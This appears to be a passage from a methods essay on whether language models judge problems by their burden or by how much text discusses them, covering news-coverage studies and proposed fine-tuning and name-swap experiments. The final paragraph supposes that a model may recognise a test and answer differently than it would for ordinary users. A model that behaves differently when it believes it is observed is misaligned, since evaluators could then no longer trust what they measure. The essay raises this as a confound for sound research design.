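American newspapers write very little about malaria, so a count of news articles would not predict that the models rank global health first. One explanation is that their answers reflect how much harm infectious diseases do, or how cheaply charities can prevent it. Another is that they repeat the most common answer to the question. A reader of the test pointed out that few people ask where to give money without already having a cause in mind. Much of the writing that addresses this question comes from *effective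 altruism*, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping that do the most good, and it often recommends global health charities.

On this view, the relevant measure of discussion is how much text mentions a problem in answer to a similar question. Suppose a million documents mention malaria, 20,000 of which discuss where to donate, and ten million mention terrorism, only 1,000 of which discuss where to donate. Terrorism then has ten times as much discussion overall, but malaria has 20 times as much in documents about where to donate. If a model favored malaria charities, a researcher who used the total counts would wrongly conclude that this contradicts the discussion hypothesis.

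The difference between the table's two columns fits this account. Malaria's burden and the total amount of text about it are the same whichever question the model answers, so neither a fixed ranking by size nor one by total discussion could produce both lists. But a well-informed adviser could also put global health first for donations and risks from AI first for careers. A small donation can buy mosquito nets, while a talented researcher may contribute more to a field that has money but lacks people.

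The answers also depended on how people phrased the question. One reader replied to the test with a prompt about a parent who had just taken a child to the hospital and wanted to do more for families with fewer options, and Gemini's answers contained nothing typical of effective altruism. When a woman who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities asked three models about money in her own words, their answers showed less influence from effective altruism than those in the original test. When prompts referred to Jewish or Muslim traditions of giving, models still recommended global health charities alongside traditional ones.

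Several people tested whether the models had adapted their answers to the person asking. One sent the donation question through a service that gives the models no personal settings and got much the same answers. Another asked in French and Spanish and saw little difference from English, but found that answers varied noticeably from one attempt to the next. None of these trials was large or systematic, and the original test collected only one answer per question from each configuration. Still, they show that a single wording can't establish what a model treats as important.

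Researchers could measure how much a problem is discussed in relation to a particular question by counting the training documents in which its name appears near relevant words. These might be "donate" or "charity" for a question about giving, and "biggest problem" or "most urgent" for a question about importance in general. Chen and colleagues counted diseases near the names of groups in the same way. If counts specific to the question predict a model's ratings better than total mentions do, studies that use total mentions have underestimated the effect of discussion.

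Total mentions already include some statements that a problem is serious, and these counts would include more. Some writers who recommend malaria charities have compared death tolls and the cost of saving a life. A model that repeats their conclusion is giving the most common answer, but that answer is common partly because malaria kills so many people. A high coefficient for such a count would therefore be a less clear sign of bias.

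Comparing answers to two questions about the same problems avoids some of this difficulty. The researcher would calculate how much each problem's rating and question-relative count change from one question to the other. Burden is the same for both questions, so it can't explain a change in rating, and neither can drama or any other fixed quality that affects both ratings equally. The two questions would have to mean the same thing, because otherwise the ratings could reasonably change with the meaning.

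Asking a model the same question in two languages comes close to varying how much a problem is discussed while holding its size fixed. A question about the world's most important problems means nearly the same in English and French, but French speakers may write about different problems. If a model rated sleeping sickness higher in French, and French text discussed it more, the disease's burden couldn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues translated their sentences about diseases and found that several models then ranked racial groups differently, so language can affect such judgments. If a model's ratings were the same in both languages, that would be weaker evidence that discussion has no effect, because the model may carry what it learned from English text into its French answers.

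## Experiments in which the amount of discussion is changed

In an experiment, the researcher changes how much coverage problems get while their size stays the same, whereas regression and balancing use the coverage that already exists. If she tosses a coin to decide which problems get extra coverage, the extra amount can't depend on how large, dramatic or novel a problem is. Apart from chance, it is therefore uncorrelated with magnitude, and the variance inflation factor is about 1.

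When the burden figures contain errors, part of the effect of a problem's size is mistaken for an effect of discussion. Random assignment also prevents this, because problems randomly chosen for extra coverage are no larger on average than the others.

The researcher still has to assume that she changed the amount of discussion and nothing else that affects the judge. Changing only the amount is hard, because people and models learn from the content of coverage as well as its amount.

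### Competing news and disaster relief

Other news sometimes changes how much coverage a disaster gets, with nearly the same effect as assigning the coverage at random. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student near Atlanta shot six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days after it struck, and its victims received relief.

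*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether news coverage makes US relief more likely, using about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The US networks' evening news covered roughly 10 percent of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief to roughly 20 percent. Disasters on the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief than others of the same type, after controlling for country and date. Also controlling for the numbers of people killed and affected reduced the difference to between 13 and 16 points. Part of this remaining difference may still not be caused by coverage, because a disaster can be severe in ways those numbers don't measure, and officials may alert reporters to disasters they already plan to help with.

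Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used *instrumental variables*, which change the predictor but have no other connection with the outcome. The first was whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster. The second was news pressure, the number of minutes the evening news spent on its top three stories, averaged over the following 40 days. Neither was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected.

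| | Change in the chance of coverage | Change in the chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster during the Olympic Games | −5 points | −6 points |
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | −4 points | −3 points |

If competing news affects relief only by reducing coverage, then

effect of coverage on relief = change in relief / change in coverage

With unrounded figures, this gives .74 for news pressure and 1.1 for the Olympics. The Olympics figure can't be the true effect, since coverage can't raise the chance of relief by more than 100 percentage points, and it shows how imprecise the method is. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate an effect of 68 percentage points, with a standard error of about 25, when they use both instruments and control for severity.

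The estimate from instrumental variables is far higher than the 13 to 16 points from ordinary regression because the two methods estimate the effect of coverage for different disasters. Competing news changes coverage only for disasters that the networks would show on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake gets both coverage and relief whatever the other news, and a small landslide usually gets neither. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 points for the borderline disasters, but probably by no more than 16 on average. Mistakes in their keyword search for news stories could explain some of the gap, since misclassified disasters lower the estimate from ordinary regression and raise the one from instrumental variables.

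The Olympics might also distract officials directly, which would violate the method's main assumption. When Eisensee and Strömberg removed the four summer Games that had raised political issues, the effect of the Games on relief barely changed. They also dropped the one-third of disasters each year that had the most competing news, and got a similar but less precise estimate of the effect of coverage. These checks make it unlikely that political crises explain the result, though officials may still be less attentive during an ordinary Olympics.

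Relief also depended on severity, so this is the mixed case. A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points, and a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. But deciding to send aid is not quite the same as judging a disaster important. An official may help the victims of a televised disaster for the good publicity, without thinking that it matters more than one that wasn't televised.

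### Deaths needed for equal coverage

Eisensee and Strömberg also calculated how many people each type of disaster must kill to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption. The calculation controls for the number of people affected, the country and the date.

| Type of disaster | Share on the evening news | Deaths needed to match one death in an eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
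| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The paper's introduction gives the figure for a drought as 40,000 deaths. This is apparently a mistake, since the table gives 2,395 for droughts and 38,920 for food shortages.

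The figure for food shortages is also very uncertain. The data contain only 38 food shortages, so 3 percent is about one of them. Their estimated newsworthiness has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and a change of that size would multiply or divide the 38,920 by about five. To match an eruption that killed 10 people, a food shortage would have to kill nearly 390,000, more than any single disaster in the data. The order of the list is more reliable than its largest numbers.

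Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got far more attention than foreign floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Coverage was also strongly related to deaths, so both the size and the type of a disaster influence how much reporters write about it.

### Altered newscasts

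*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports two experiments at Yale University that directly measured how important people thought national problems were. The researchers paid residents of New Haven $20 to watch television news on four consecutive days. They had inserted older stories about one national problem and cut other stories to make room, but the participants thought they were seeing the previous evening's broadcast. Participants rated the importance of eight problems the day before the first broadcast and again the day after the last.

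The first experiment took place in November 1980. Thirteen people saw four stories, totaling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defense, and 15 saw no stories on defense. Each problem's importance score was the sum of four answers and could range from 4 to 20. After adjusting for people's first answers, defense scored 1.7 points higher among those who had seen the stories. In that group, defense rose from sixth to second among the eight problems, while its rank in the other group stayed about the same.

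The second experiment had three groups of 14 or 15 people, and each group saw stories about a different problem. The table shows how far each group's final scores were above or below the scores predicted from its first answers.

| Problem rated | Saw pollution stories | Saw inflation stories | Saw defense stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | +1.53 | −.71 | −.23 |
| Inflation | −.11 | +.11 | −.06 |
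| Defense | −.44 | −.34 | +.76 |

Stories about pollution and defense raised how important people considered those problems, but eight stories about inflation had no clear effect. Inflation's average rating was already 18.5 out of 20 before the stories, so it had little room to rise. The same difficulty would arise with a language model that rates every serious problem 95 out of 100. Asking the model which of two problems is more important would help.

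The experiments changed the content of the news along with the amount. The added stories reported dilapidated equipment in the National Guard, Soviet superiority in tanks and recruits with too little education to use advanced weapons. Even viewers who rated the problem only by its size would have had reason to raise their ratings. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the amount of coverage by showing one group a single story and another group several stories containing the same facts.

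The importance score also has a weakness, because one of its four questions was about how much people talked about the problem. News could raise that answer simply by giving people something to talk about. The researchers also assigned whole viewing sessions, rather than individuals, to each version of the news. Each session had five to ten people, who sometimes chatted during the broadcasts, so the 28 and 44 participants provide less evidence than the same numbers of independent viewers would.

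People who remembered more of the added stories didn't raise their ratings more. They should have if the stories worked by making examples easy to recall, as the availability heuristic suggests. With first answers held fixed, the correlation between stories recalled and final importance was −.13 in the first experiment and −.20 in the second, neither significantly different from zero. In the second experiment, people who thought of more objections to the stories raised their ratings less, with a correlation of −.40. These results don't support an effect of memory, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

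In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later reported a longer series of such experiments, along with analyses of opinion surveys. They again found that problems covered at length in the national news became more important to viewers.

### Burden crossed with number of documents

The closest equivalent for a language model is to change its training text. No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of training text about a problem and then measured how highly the model rates the problem's importance. But the design is simple, and it can avoid the main weakness of the Yale experiments by keeping the reported facts the same.

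The researcher invents 72 diseases and gives each one a burden of 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million DALYs a year. She then writes 10, 100 or 1,000 documents about each disease, so that each of the nine combinations of burden and number of documents has eight diseases. Burden and discussion are uncorrelated in this *factorial* design because every level of one occurs equally often with every level of the other. If the two predictors explain 70 percent of the variance in the ratings, each standardized coefficient has a standard error of about .07. The standard error would be about .15 for 72 real problems whose burden and discussion correlate at .90.

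The documents have to differ in number but not in what they imply about a disease's seriousness, which places several demands on the text:

- **Equal burden figures.** Exactly ten documents about each disease state its burden. The others cover neutral subjects, such as how the disease got its name or how doctors recognize it.
- **Neutral tone.** No document calls a disease a crisis or describes a charity run for its victims, since either would suggest that people take it seriously.
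- **Varied wording.** The documents are not copies of each other, because a model might simply memorize a repeated passage.
- **Random names.** Chance decides which name gets which combination, in case some names sound more frightening than others. In a second training run, the researcher gives the names different combinations.

Even this design can't hold everything fixed. A disease with 10 documents has its burden stated in all of them, while a disease with 1,000 has it stated in only one in a hundred. The figure may be harder for the model to learn when it is scattered among so many other documents. In a second version, every document could state the burden, but the figures for heavily discussed diseases would then be repeated more often. If discussion had an effect in both versions, that effect would be hard to explain by how well the model had learned the figures.

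The table shows example ratings for four of the nine combinations. In the last column, the model rates diseases by burden, but it learns the figures well only for diseases with many documents.

| Burden and documents | Discussion hypothesis (pure form) | Magnitude hypothesis | Mixed case | Magnitude, poorly learned for rare names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small burden, few documents | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
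| Small burden, many documents | 70 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Large burden, few documents | 30 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| Large burden, many documents | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under the pure discussion hypothesis, having many documents raises the rating by 40 points whatever the burden. Under the magnitude hypothesis it has no effect, and in the mixed case it adds 20 points. In the last column, it adds 15 points for a large burden and subtracts 15 for a small one, so the average effect is zero. The researcher would have to look at small and large burdens separately to see that discussion made a difference.

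Real neglected diseases are mostly like the "large burden, few documents" row, where a model that hasn't learned the figures gives too low a rating. If the list contained only diseases with large burdens, the last column would look like the mixed case. Asking the model for its own burden figures would again help tell the two apart.

### Fine-tuning and invented problems

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain a large model on altered text, but they could *fine-tune* an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents. An experiment on the 72 diseases needs 26,640 documents, or about 13 million words at 500 words each, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

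But discussion may have a different effect in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In pretraining, malaria comes up in texts on colonial history, travel, insects and medicine, which are scattered among texts on everything else. In fine-tuning, a model might be trained on thousands of documents about invented diseases in one block, with no other text afterwards. The documents could have an unusually strong effect because they are so concentrated and recent, or an unusually weak one because the model formed its associations with the word "important" long before it was trained on them.

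Mixing the documents thinly into ordinary text would make fine-tuning more like pretraining. A researcher could also pretrain a small model from scratch, but large models may behave differently, as they did when comparing rivers.

An invented disease also lacks the context of a real one. A disease that causes 10 million DALYs a year worldwide should appear in mortality tables, medical textbooks and the budgets of health ministries. If only ten documents mention it, a model may reasonably give the figure little weight. This would lower the ratings of large, little-discussed diseases, which are among those on which the hypotheses disagree most, and bring the result closer to what the discussion hypothesis predicts.

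Using real problems avoids this objection. The researcher could take 40 obscure diseases, choose 20 at random, and fine-tune a model on extra neutral documents about those 20. She would then compare how much the model's ratings of the two groups had changed. The diseases' true burdens, victims and symptoms would stay the same, and the model would already know something about each. This works only for obscure problems, because a thousand new documents might greatly increase the amount of text about podoconiosis but would barely change the amount about malaria.

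For malaria, she would have to remove documents instead and pretrain the model again. This would also remove facts about malaria's burden unless she kept the documents that contain them. Kauk's proposal, by contrast, would withhold published estimates of AI risk from training but leave most of the discussion in place.

### The same figures under different names

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than changing the training text. An early example is the 2024 benchmark *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias. The two prompts in each pair differed mainly in a part meant to cause the bias, such as the recent example in the availability test.

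GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, scored .13 for availability bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. This is a modest effect. Under the scoring formula used for most of the tests, a model that answered 46 percent to one prompt and 40 percent to the other would score about .13.

A *name-swap test* comes closer to measuring the effect of discussion in training text. The researcher gives a model the same description of a problem's burden under a famous name, an obscure name and an invented name, and asks it to rate the problem's importance each time. The prompts contain the same amount of text, but the training text contains far more about the famous name than about the others. Apart from random variation, any difference in the ratings must come from the name.

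The description has to be believable for every disease name it is paired with. If the prompt says malaria causes 4,000 DALYs a year worldwide, the model's answer may instead reflect the true figure from its training data, which is in the tens of millions. But 4,000 DALYs a year in one unnamed district could plausibly be caused by malaria, podoconiosis or a disease the researcher made up.

Suppose a model rates the district's problem at 70 when it is malaria, 55 when it is podoconiosis and 50 when the name is invented. This would show that the model doesn't rely on the supplied figure alone, but not that the amount of training text about each disease causes the differences. The model also has information that malaria can spread, that it kills children and that cheap nets help prevent it, and any of these could justify a higher rating. The invented name might get a low rating simply because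 the model gives some weight to the possibility that the disease doesn't exist.

Using many names would help to separate these explanations. The researcher could count how often each of 40 real diseases appears in training text and see whether the ratings rise with the counts. This brings back some of the problems of regression, because common names differ from rare ones in other ways. But all the diseases have the same stated burden, and she could include their other known properties, such as whether they spread from person to person, in both the description and the regression. She would also have to control for their true worldwide burdens, which are correlated with the counts and could still influence the model's ratings.

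Supplying the figures tests how a model uses information, not what it has learned. Suppose a model rates malaria at 85 and podoconiosis at 40 when the prompt contains no figures, but at 70 and 55 when the prompt gives both diseases the same figures. The gap falls from 45 points to 15. Some of that 30-point drop may reflect malaria's larger true burden, and some may reflect the model's lack of information about how much harm podoconiosis does. The name-swap test can't separate the two. Even if the gap disappeared, discussion could still influence the model's ordinary ratings by determining which death tolls it has learned.

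### When familiar names outweigh supplied facts

Models sometimes choose a familiar answer that a fact in the prompt rules out. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that excluded one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose the excluded scientist in 2.5 to 37.2 percent of cases. They often did so even when they could state the relevant fact correctly in a separate question.

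Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to names and associations that are much more frequent in pretraining text, but their experiment didn't vary frequency. Their supporting theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which largely amounts to assuming that the model will favor the more frequent association. The error rates do show that a model can fail to use a fact given in its prompt, and the name-swap test is also meant to detect this failure.

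Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models whether users' requests were safe, with and without a short explanation of unfamiliar terms. The models changed their verdicts less often when the words in a request were common in a large collection of web text. They changed fewer than 30 percent of their verdicts in a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and about twice as many in a set of English requests built around slang and events too recent for most of the models to know.

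Alloula and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely on strong prior beliefs about familiar material. But explaining a word adds no information if the model already interprets it correctly, so keeping the verdict may be correct. The study also compared different requests instead of changing how often the same words appeared in training, and it measured verdicts about safety, not importance.

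If the pattern holds for importance, giving a model a burden figure will change its rating of malaria less than its rating of an obscure disease. The researcher can test this by giving every name several figures, such as 400, 4,000 and 40,000 DALYs a year. Suppose each tenfold increase raises the rating by 20 points under an invented name but by only 5 under malaria. The malaria rating would then depend mostly on what the model already associates with malaria. A test with one figure per name could miss this, because the two ratings might be equal at that figure.

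Alloula and colleagues also changed the definition of "unsafe" and found that the models often kept applying their usual one. In the multilingual set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5 percent. When the researchers called the categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety, the models changed their answers more than twice as often. The word "importance" may have a similar effect. A researcher could test this by running the name-swap test twice with the same rule for sorting problems by burden, calling the groups "important" and "unimportant" in one version and "1" and "2" in the other. If swapping the names affected the answers only in the first version, the model could use the figures but was influenced by what it had learned to call important.

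A model may also recognize that it is being tested, especially if the prompt contains a disease that doesn't exist. It might then follow the supplied figures more carefully than it would for an ordinary user, which would hide an effect of the name. Iyengar and colleagues faced the same risk with people. They told participants that the study was about how the public evaluates news programs, and placed the questions about importance among many others. No participant expressed suspicion afterwards. For a language model, the researcher could ask for a draft health budget covering ten real diseases in one district, then ask again with the burden figures of two of them swapped. Comparing the budgets would show how much the allocations depend on the figures and how much on the names, without inventing a disease or asking directly about importance.
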